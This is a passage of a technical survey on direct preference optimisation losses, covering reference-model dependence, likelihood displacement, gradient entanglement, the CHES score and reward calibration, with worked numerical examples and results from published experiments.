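| DPO | 26.8, 29.9 | 16.3, 23.9 | 40.3, 40.3 | 32.6, 35.3 |
| SimPO | 32.1, 32.7 | 21.0, 24.4 | 44.5, 44.5 | 33.8, 35.9 |

Most scores rose, but DPO and SimPO gained nothing on the length-controlled measure with Llama-3. Their raw win rates with that model rose by 3.2 and 6.1 points, which suggests that their answers got longer. The comparison is also uneven, because Li and colleagues trained their own versions for three epochs but used public checkpoints from the SimPO project for the original losses.

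If the trained model no longer depended on the link function, the InSPO versions should score about the same. On the length-controlled measure, the range across the five losses narrowed from 16.0 to 8.8 points with Llama-3 and from 11.8 to 8.1 with Mistral. The scores converged somewhat, but the choice of loss still matters a great deal.

Li and colleagues also averaged the InSPO loss with the ordinary DPO loss, which trains the policy without a competitor in its input. With Llama-3, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.3% to 44.1%. The improvement is consistent with a mismatch between training and deployment in the pure InSPO loss, although they introduced the average to control length.

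### The case for depending on the reference

The counterargument is that a KL-regularized policy should change with its reference. Preference data compare only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. Where the reward doesn't favor one response over another, the policy should therefore keep the reference's relative probabilities.

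Suppose the reference is 20 times as likely to write a natural answer as an awkward paraphrase, and annotators are evenly split between the two. DPO's optimum keeps the ratio at 20 to 1, because an even split favors neither answer. HyPO's optimum is about 4.5 to 1, because HyPO clips the reference gap for votes in favor of the paraphrase but not for votes against it, so evenly split votes still move the policy. A policy that ignored the reference and matched the votes would write both equally often.

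Matching the votes becomes much worse when there are many bad responses. Suppose annotators prefer one good answer to each of a million bad ones 99.9% of the time. If the ratio of any two responses' probabilities has to equal those preference odds, each bad answer is 1/999 as likely as the good one. Together the bad answers are about 1,001 times as likely as the good one, so the policy writes the good answer about 0.1% of the time. A competent reference model prevents this by giving the bad answers almost no probability to begin with.

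This argument supports the KL-regularized objective more than it supports DPO's loss on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty uses the reference's probability for every response that the policy samples. In DPO, the reference enters the loss only through the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses in each training pair. A DPO model's prior information about other responses comes from its starting checkpoint, which is usually the same model as the reference. Changing the reference while keeping the starting checkpoint therefore removes less prior information than the Bayesian argument suggests.

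### Two criteria for moving between reference and preferences

One can ask how the optimum should change with the weight on the reference, instead of making it independent of the reference. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* and its successor, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), propose criteria for this change. Their target is the policy in the last example, whose probability ratios equal the annotators' preference odds. Hu and colleagues call this policy BT-optimal, after Bradley and Terry.

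The strong interpolation criterion requires the best policy to move from the BT-optimal policy to the reference as the regularization coefficient rises from its lowest value to its highest. The weak criterion has the same endpoint but starts from a degenerate policy that always produces the single best response. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO meet only the weak criterion, and that no loss in a broad family that includes both can meet the strong one.

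The degenerate policy appears because the optimal margins of DPO and IPO are proportional to 1/β, so as β approaches zero, even a slight preference outweighs any reference. Hu and colleagues' own loss, EXPO, has a version that adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EXPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

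The first term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference. The second raises the likelihood of responses sampled from the reference. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* introduced the same loss under the name TYPO.

For a prompt with only two possible responses, the EXPO optimum has a simple form. If annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$ and the reference writes it with probability $q$, the best policy writes it with probability $(p+\lambda q)/(1+\lambda)$, a weighted average. With $p$ = 73% and $q$ = 20%, the optimal probabilities are:

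| Coefficient (β or λ) | DPO | IPO | EXPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

A second version of EXPO uses least squares to fit the policy's preference probability to a weighted average of the annotators' and the reference model's preference probabilities. Hu and colleagues confirmed the pattern with three responses whose BT-optimal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a coefficient of 0.00001, EXPO converged to those values, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response.

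The other criterion, preservation, is that training should leave the reference unchanged on prompts where it is already optimal while improving it elsewhere. Suppose the reference gives these three responses their BT-optimal probabilities on one prompt, but probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on another. DPO at β = 1 improves the second set to 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19, but it also changes the first set to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When the policy equals the reference, the margin is zero regardless of the annotators' preferences, so the loss has the same value whether or not the reference is already optimal. Hu and colleagues prove that this trade-off affects the whole family of losses. EXPO leaves the first set unchanged because the same policy minimizes both of its terms.

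Whether DPO's behavior is a failure depends on the goal. Raising the probability of the best response from 0.6 to 0.78 increases the average reward, which is the aim of the KL-regularized objective. The BT-optimal policy instead turns annotator disagreement into varied output, which is attractive for creative writing but less so for a factual question that 10% of annotators got wrong. Hu and colleagues accept that the value of the strong criterion depends on the application. The example with a million bad answers also shows why one would not want λ to be zero in practice.

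With one label per pair, DPO's optimal margin is infinite, so its minimizer does not depend on the reference at any β. IPO still adds a finite amount to the reference gap, and EXPO still averages. In practice, DPO-trained models do reflect their reference. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* attributes this to early stopping and other limits on training. If a run stops at roughly the same margin whatever the reference, the final policy gap is the reference gap plus that margin, and the reference affects the trained model only because training is incomplete.

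Both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO in tests with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and on movie reviews. But EXPO's first term is very sensitive to length when computed over whole responses. The worked pair has a policy gap of 42, which puts the term below $10^{-18}$, so the preference has no practical effect on training.

### Experiments with other references

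In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether a stronger model makes a better reference by replacing the usual one, a copy of the starting model, with two more capable models. A stronger reference helped only when it was similar to the model being trained, for example in architecture or pretraining data, though it did not need the same tokenizer. The offset may explain this. When the reference is a different model, margins don't start at zero, and their initial values reflect differences in style and training data as well as in quality.

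Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by making the reference from the starting model. They train it once with DPO or SimPO, use the result as the reference, and then train the original model with DPO on the same pairs. At β = 0.1, a pair whose gap rose by 20 in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.50 for an unchanged pair and 0.12 for a pair whose gap fell by 20. Pairs that the model could learn in the first run therefore count for more. With Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B models, the method raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard.

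With the new reference, the gradient on those pairs also fades at a larger policy gap, so part of the gain could come from moving the policy further. Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for every method, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Using several references might combine their strengths. If the objective has a weighted KL penalty for each, the exact optimum uses a geometric mean of the references, and the offset for a pair is the weighted average of their gaps. With equal weights, gaps of −3 and 3 cancel out. Wu and Echarghaoui tested two approximate methods, one of which averages the DPO losses instead, with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. On a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with any of six of the references did better than every combination. On UltraFeedback, only one combination did better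 than ordinary DPO, and the difference was within the error bars.

The choice of single reference made little difference. The correlation between a reference's accuracy and that of the trained policy was 0.25 (standard error 0.10) on the safety data and 0.06 (standard error 0.31) on UltraFeedback. The exception was Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven, which was often confidently wrong and produced the worst policy. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the output grammatical, while the preference pairs supply most of the training signal. But they measured only how well the policy ranked test pairs, so the experiments don't directly test the text it generates. They also used just 5,000 training pairs and a small policy.

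The strongest experimental evidence that the reference matters comes from cases where it has lost a behavior. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to drop rare outputs. If developers distill first and then use the small model as both policy and reference, both may give almost no probability to a desirable but rare response. Sampling then rarely finds the response, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from relearning it. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten gives a log-ratio of 11.5, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 1.15 points of reward each time the policy writes it.

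Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes on such pairs. This happens only when the policy gap is far above the reference gap. A policy initialized as a copy of the reference starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, however rare the chosen response is. If that response is initially a million times less likely than the rejected one, the weight at β = 0.1 is still 0.20 when training has made them equally likely.

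The first experiments tested the order of alignment and distillation on mixtures of Gaussians, where lost behaviors can be counted. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model could represent six, and the distilled model three or four. Training aimed to concentrate on one target cluster. Over 20 random seeds, aligning the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more stable results than the reverse order with PPO, GRPO and DPO. In language-model experiments with SmolLM2, aligning a 360-million-parameter model before distillation led to a better 135-million-parameter model than distilling first, with both PPO and DPO.

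This is good evidence that alignment has trouble recovering what a model has lost, but it does not isolate the effect of the reference. Distilling first also changes the starting policy and the number of parameters available during alignment. Training the same 135-million-parameter model against each of the two references would show how much of the difference comes from the reference.

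## Chosen responses that become less likely under DPO

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training language models with DPO on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The loss fell, but in one model the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 40 percentage points in the first five steps, and the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% in the steepest drop.

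### Training on "No" over "Never"

Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The answer was a single token. When "No" was the chosen answer, the statement expressed the view that the ends justify the means. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, Razin and colleagues ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1 on one randomly chosen prompt. They did this ten times for each pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

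Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interactions between many training examples or tokens, or to the fine-tuning stage. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one prompt with one-token answers, and this setup has no other examples or tokens that could interact. Falls in the chosen response's probability also occurred without the fine-tuning stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

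| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

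When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to variants of the chosen answer, such as a lowercase "yes" or "yes" with a leading space. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two answers were similar.

The table makes the effect look more lasting than it was. Each fall is the largest between any two steps of a run, and it often followed a rise. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was 18 to 86 percentage points more likely after 100 steps than before DPO. These four rows don't meet Razin and colleagues' formal definition of displacement, which compares the start of training with the end. The shift toward "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary. After 25 steps, "no" with a space in front had gained 90 percentage points. The experiment establishes that DPO can move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning, but the model at step 5 was very different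 from the model at step 25.

### Refusal training that reduces refusals

The same group's second experiment measured displacement from start to end in a more realistic setting. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other responses, and a reward model broke ties.

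After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on held-out prompts were similar. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. Since the training data never rewarded helpfulness, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals.

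Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause.

### What the loss permits

The DPO loss can't prevent chosen responses from becoming less likely, because it doesn't change when the chosen and rejected log-probabilities fall by the same amount. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss remains a minimizer if, for a given prompt, we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability in any way over the other responses.

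Suppose a policy writes the chosen response with probability 0.4, the rejected one with probability 0.1, and something else half the time. Dividing the first two by 10 gives 0.04 and 0.01, and leaves 0.95 for everything else. The chosen response is still four times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss does not change, whether the 0.95 goes to excellent answers or terrible ones. The KL-regularized objective would differ between these cases, because it depends on every response the policy might write.

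This invariance permits displacement but doesn't produce it. If every response had its own independent logit, a DPO step would raise the chosen logit and lower the rejected one by the same amount. For a step of size 1, the chosen log-probability would change at the rate

$$1 - \pi(y_w\mid x) + \pi(y_l\mid x),$$

which is 0.7 in this example and never negative. The chosen response can fall only because responses share parameters.

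### How the rejected response pulls the chosen one down

As in the first section, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are a loss's incentive coefficients, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Taking the inner product of the update $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$ with each gradient gives the equations that Chen and colleagues use:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) = d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle,$$

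$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) = d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

The second term of the first equation is how much pushing down the rejected response changes the log-probability of the chosen one. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling "gradient entanglement". It finds that the two log-probabilities move together when the inner product of their gradients is large relative to the gradients' norms.

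With DPO's equal coefficients, the chosen response falls if $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$, and the rejected one rises if it exceeds $\|s_l\|^2$. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the first condition becomes

$$\rho\,\|s_l\| > \|s_w\|.$$

So similar gradients alone can't make the chosen response less likely under DPO. The rejected response's gradient must also be longer than the chosen one's.

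For other losses, the signs depend on the ratio $d_w/d_l$. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2, and ρ is 0.8, so the inner product is 1.6. Keeping $d_l$ at 1 and raising $d_w$ gives these rates of change:

| $d_w/d_l$ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
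| 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both responses become less likely when the ratio is below 1.6 and more likely when it is above 2.5. The range between these values is the one from the first section, $\rho\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$ to $\|s_l\|/(\rho\|s_w\|)$, which Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band. Its upper end is 1/ρ² times its lower end, so the band narrows as the gradients become more similar. At ρ = 0.95, it would run only from 1.9 to 2.1.

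In this example, protecting the chosen response's probability slows the growth of the margin. The margin grows fastest in the DPO row because DPO mostly lowers the probability of the rejected response, and its loss depends only on the margin.

Giving up the invariance to a common log-probability shift doesn't always help. For example, when the chosen response is three times as long as the rejected one, SimPO gives its log-probability only 1/3 as much weight, and the chosen response's probability may then fall faster than under DPO.

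### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

These equations explain why the chosen response becomes less likely, but not which responses become more likely. Razin and colleagues use the model's embeddings to explain the latter for one-token responses. The network turns the prompt into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, its unembedding. The logit of $z$ is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$.

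A DPO step adds a multiple of the hidden state $h$ to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's, which affects only those two logits. It also moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

The following example has two dimensions and three tokens. The first coordinate stands for agreement, and "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No". The hidden embedding is (0, 1), so each token's starting logit is the second coordinate of its vector. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (2, 2).

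| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Logit change from moving $h$ | Logit change from moving unembeddings | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | 0.09 | −8 | −1 | −10.3 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0.24 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 |

The last column gives rates for a very small step. Moving from "Never" toward "No" is a move toward agreement, because "No" is the milder of the two. "Yes" gains the most, although it isn't in the training pair. "No" becomes slightly less likely because its logit grows much more slowly than that of "Yes".

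The real models have a similar geometry. Razin and colleagues decomposed the difference between the two unembeddings into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the parallel part had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14, so nearly all of the movement was perpendicular to the vector for "No". The perpendicular part was longer for every model and pair they tested.

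### The squeezing effect

Razin and colleagues also examine Ren and Sutherland's earlier proposal that displacement comes from a squeezing effect. Pushing down one token's probability through a softmax moves most of the lost probability to tokens that were already likely.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to a popular token, 0.2 to the chosen token and 0.1 to the rejected token. A gradient step of size 1 that aims only to lower the rejected token's log-probability raises the other two logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, by 0.7 and 0.2. After renormalizing, the popular token's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.26, while the chosen token's falls at a rate of 0.24.

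But DPO also pushes the chosen token up. With both pushes, the chosen token rises at a rate of 0.9 and the popular one falls at a rate of 0.1. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with one-token answers, the chosen token never becomes less likely if the hidden embedding is fixed. In the example with "Yes", if $h$ were fixed, only the unembeddings would move, and the log-probability of "No" would rise at a rate of 0.4. Razin and colleagues conclude that the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement, which also depends on how the hidden embeddings move.

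The proof doesn't rule out that squeezing plays a role when responses are longer. Once two responses diverge, the model conditions on different preceding text for each. At later positions in the rejected response, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected tokens without directly raising that of a chosen token, so probability can collect on whichever token was already most likely.

### The CHES score

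For longer responses, Razin and colleagues reduce their analysis to a score that one can compute before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w,H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

With equal coefficients, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$. The CHES score reverses the sign and replaces the gradients with the summed embeddings $H_w$ and $H_l$, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen log-probability. For example, if $H_w$ is (2, 0) and $H_l$ is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If $H_l$ is (0, 3) instead, the score is −4.

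The substitution simplifies the full formula, in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The score replaces all of these coefficients with 1. On average, over 69% of the original coefficients were positive. The theory also treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, whereas in a real network they are outputs of shared layers.

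The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model with DPO on each subset. In every model they tested, the chosen log-probability fell more at higher percentiles, while on the lowest-scoring pairs the chosen responses became more likely. The edit distance between the responses, which an earlier paper had suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of their last hidden embeddings.

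Response length affects the score. Hidden embeddings for different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle$. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This fits the condition that the rejected gradient must have the larger norm, since a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

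### Filtering the refusal data

Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version of the score in the refusal experiment to avoid selecting pairs by length. They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained the original models on these alone. They compared this with two other remedies: adding a term that raises the chosen response's likelihood, and training on pairs from other models in which human raters had labeled exactly one response a refusal.

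| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| With an added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| On human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| On the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the added term |

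Filtering made the models refuse more often, but it did not stop displacement. The chosen refusals still became much less likely, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals.

The filtered set contains only about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. Training on so few pairs involves far fewer updates, which could explain why refusals didn't drop but not why they rose. The comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, which would have separated the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of using fewer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

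Pairs tended to have high CHES scores when both responses were refusals or neither was, and low scores when only one was. Training on only the two-refusal pairs, or only the pairs without a refusal, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs. A developer who already has refusal labels could therefore select the mixed pairs directly. The CHES score should be more useful when there are no labels for the relevant property.

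### Effects of other pairs in the dataset

Displacement can occur with a single pair, but additional pairs can make it worse. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on one preference pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, as intended. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

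Their own theorem, however, predicts that a response's probability will rise if its win rate in the data is higher than the win rate the current model predicts. A response that wins its only comparison has an observed win rate of 100%, which is higher than any the model can predict, so its probability should always rise. But the theorem's formula for the change includes only the response's own gradient, not its overlap with the gradients of other responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the drops in probability to this kind of overlap between responses with related meanings.

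Razin and colleagues work out, for one-token answers, how training on a second pair can make the first pair's chosen answer less likely. This can happen when the pairs contradict each other, with the token chosen for one prompt rejected for the other, but it can also happen without a contradiction. Suppose "No" is the chosen answer to the first prompt, and "Yes" is chosen over "Sure" for a different prompt. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.20 and "Sure" 0.05 on the first prompt, training on the second pair also lowers the probability of "No" there. The training raises "Yes" relative to "Sure" on both prompts, and because "Yes" starts out more probable than "Sure" on the first, some of its gain comes from "No". This requires the two prompts' hidden embeddings to have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts in the subset they checked.

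### Incentive coefficients that adjust during training

Chen and colleagues compare DPO with losses that have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. One example is DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning. If $a$ and $b$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its coefficients are

$$d_w = \sigma(-a), \qquad d_l = \sigma(b).$$

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1 under both DPO and DIL-BCE. If both log-ratios then fall by 2, the DPO ratio stays at 1, but the DIL-BCE ratio rises to 0.881/0.119, or 7.4. The upward push on the chosen response gets stronger and the downward push on the rejected one gets weaker, which counteracts the fall. Since the ratio starts at 1, the chosen response can still become less likely at first, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that training may reach the desired pattern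 only after an early stage.

In the experiments, DIL-BCE stayed inside the band. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which adds a constant to $d_w$, often reached the upper end or went beyond it, and both responses became more likely. DDRO (Direct Density Ratio Optimization) also treats the two responses separately, but it left the band when used to train Pythia-2.8B, so having separate terms does not guarantee staying inside the band.

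### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the coefficients of an existing loss. Its target for $d_w/d_l$ is

$$r^* = \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|},$$

which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale and therefore leaves the most room for random variation in either direction. Dividing each gradient by its own length would give the same ratio. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* also proposes a method based on normalized gradients, as well as one that uses token-level information.

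If the current ratio is $r$ and the target is $r^*$, reward calibration multiplies $d_w$ by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divides $d_l$ by the same number. This changes the gradients of the loss but not its value. In the numerical example, DPO has $r = 1$ and the target is 2, so the coefficients become 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen log-probability then rises at a rate of 0.28 and the rejected one falls at 0.57. The gap grows at 0.85, less than half of DPO's 1.8.

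Computing the full gradient norms at every step would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues use only the gradients of the output layer, or of the last adapter when they train adapters. They also average the ratios over recent steps to reduce noise. On Mistral-7B, a training run took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. Across several losses and models, calibration made it more common for the chosen response to keep its probability while the rejected response's probability fell. The theory describes infinitesimal steps along the plain gradient, but the experiments used AdamW and batches of many pairs, so the theory does not guarantee the signs at any given step.

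The effect on model quality was less consistent. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics after training on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
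| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The two large gains, for DPO and DDRO on Mistral-7B, are the hardest to interpret. The original DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, but its 37.6% on the GSM8K math problems was normal for this group of models. The original DDRO model had the same scores as the DPO model on three benchmarks, including ARC, and scored zero on both math tests. Two different losses are unlikely to produce identical scores through gradual displacement. An outright failure in training or evaluation seems more likely, and calibration may have helped by preventing a crash.

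Elsewhere, most changes were under half a point. Calibration helped the smaller Pythia-2.8B more, raising its ARC score from 34.0% to 37.1% with DPO and from 32.6% to 37.0% with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.6% against its baseline, compared with 51.4% for the calibrated DIL-BCE model, whose loss already kept the likelihood of the chosen response from falling. This pattern supports Chen and colleagues' view that the method helps mainly when the original training is unstable or lowers the likelihood of both responses.

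### When displacement is harmless

Arguably, a fall in the chosen response's probability often doesn't matter, because the exact wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely to begin with. The chosen response in the worked pair from the first section has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30, or about one chance in ten trillion. If this falls to −40, users won't notice, because the model was already very unlikely to write that exact text. They would notice a change in the total probability of good answers, which the chosen log-probability doesn't measure.

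Razin and colleagues accept much of this. They call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. Since DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, they infer that displacement is probably often benign in general chat training.

When DPO makes a chosen response less likely, the harm depends partly on how many acceptable answers the prompt has. A request for a birthday message has many, so probability lost by one good answer can easily move to another. A math problem has few correct solutions, and probability that moves away from one of them almost always goes to an error. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO lowered scores on math and reasoning benchmarks in earlier studies.

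Another factor is whether the two responses differ in the property that matters. Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer gives the model a direction that separates refusing from complying. Two refusals differ mostly in wording and tone, so moving the model away from one can also move it away from refusing, just as moving it away from "Never" moved it toward "Yes".

The log-probability of the chosen responses is a poor test of harm. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell by 27.7 with the filtered pairs and rose by 28.6 with the added likelihood term, but the model trained on the filtered pairs refused more often. Razin and colleagues give a formula for which longer responses become more likely, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to predict, so a developer has to sample from the trained model and check what it writes.

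## Ranking accuracy that rises while generation collapses

Ranking accuracy is no more reliable than the chosen log-probability for detecting harm to a model's generation. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found in *ECHO* (2026) that a model can pick the best of four responses in 99.5% of unseen lists while nearly everything it writes repeats a single token.

### Training on ranked driving decisions

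The model was Llama-2-7B, and the main loss trains it to put four responses in order. Each response's score $s$ is its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The loss applies the Plackett-Luce model to these scores, with $y^{(1)}$ as the best response and $y^{(4)}$ as the worst:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\frac{e^{\beta s(y^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{4}e^{\beta s(y^{(j)})}}.$$

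With only two responses, this is SimPO's loss without the target margin.

The main dataset has 5,383 lists, each ranking driving decisions by how severe their physical consequences would be. Li and colleagues adapted it from their earlier work on language models that drive in a simulator. They also trained on UltraFeedback, mostly as pairs.

After three passes over the driving lists (504 steps), the model ordered more than 94% of held-out pairs correctly. But 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost went to one token, "textt", to which the base model had given an extremely low probability. This differs from the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to tokens that were already likely. By the end, the average log-probability per token was about −13 for the chosen responses and −65 for the rejected ones, so the model would write neither.

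### The common-mode offset

As in the "No" and "Never" example, a token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding with the final hidden state, here written $h_t$ for position $t$. Li and colleagues ran the trained model and the base model on the same text and split the difference between their hidden states into two parts:

$$h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}} = \bar b + r_t.$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average difference over all positions in a sample of rejected responses, and $r_t$ is the remainder at position $t$. They call $\bar b$ the common-mode offset because nearly the same vector appears at every position. The offsets of chosen and rejected responses had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996 with each other, and the offsets of individual rejected responses typically had cosine similarities above 0.97 with their mean.

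To see why the margin hardly reacts, add a small vector δ to every hidden state. The logit of each token $v$ changes by $W_v\cdot\delta$, where $W_v$ is its unembedding. The log-probability of the token actually in the text therefore changes by approximately

$$(W_{y_t}-\bar W_t)\cdot\delta,$$

where $\bar W_t$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the model's probabilities at that position. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the averages of $W_{y_t}-\bar W_t$ over the chosen and the rejected response. The margin then changes by $(g_w-g_l)\cdot\delta$. Across a dataset of pairs, the first-order change in the loss depends on δ only through a weighted average of these differences, which is a single direction. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a shared shift can point almost anywhere without affecting the loss to first order.

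Shift invariance means that adding the same number to every score leaves the loss exactly unchanged. Adding the same vector to every hidden state only approximates such a shift, because it changes each score by a slightly different amount, depending on the tokens and their context. The trained offsets are also far too large for a first-order argument to apply.

A large offset can leave the margin nearly unchanged for another reason. Suppose it raises the logit of one rare token by 40 and changes no other logit. If that token started with a log-probability of −25 at each position of the chosen response and −24 at each position of the rejected one, the log-probabilities of all other tokens fall by about 15 and 16, respectively. Both scores fall sharply, but the margin grows by only 1.

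To measure the effect, Li and colleagues added each trained offset to the base model's hidden states and rescored 200 held-out lists. The table gives changes in nats, the units of natural logarithms. A drop of one nat divides a probability by 2.7.

| Run | Chosen score, per token | Rejected score, per token | Average size of the change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
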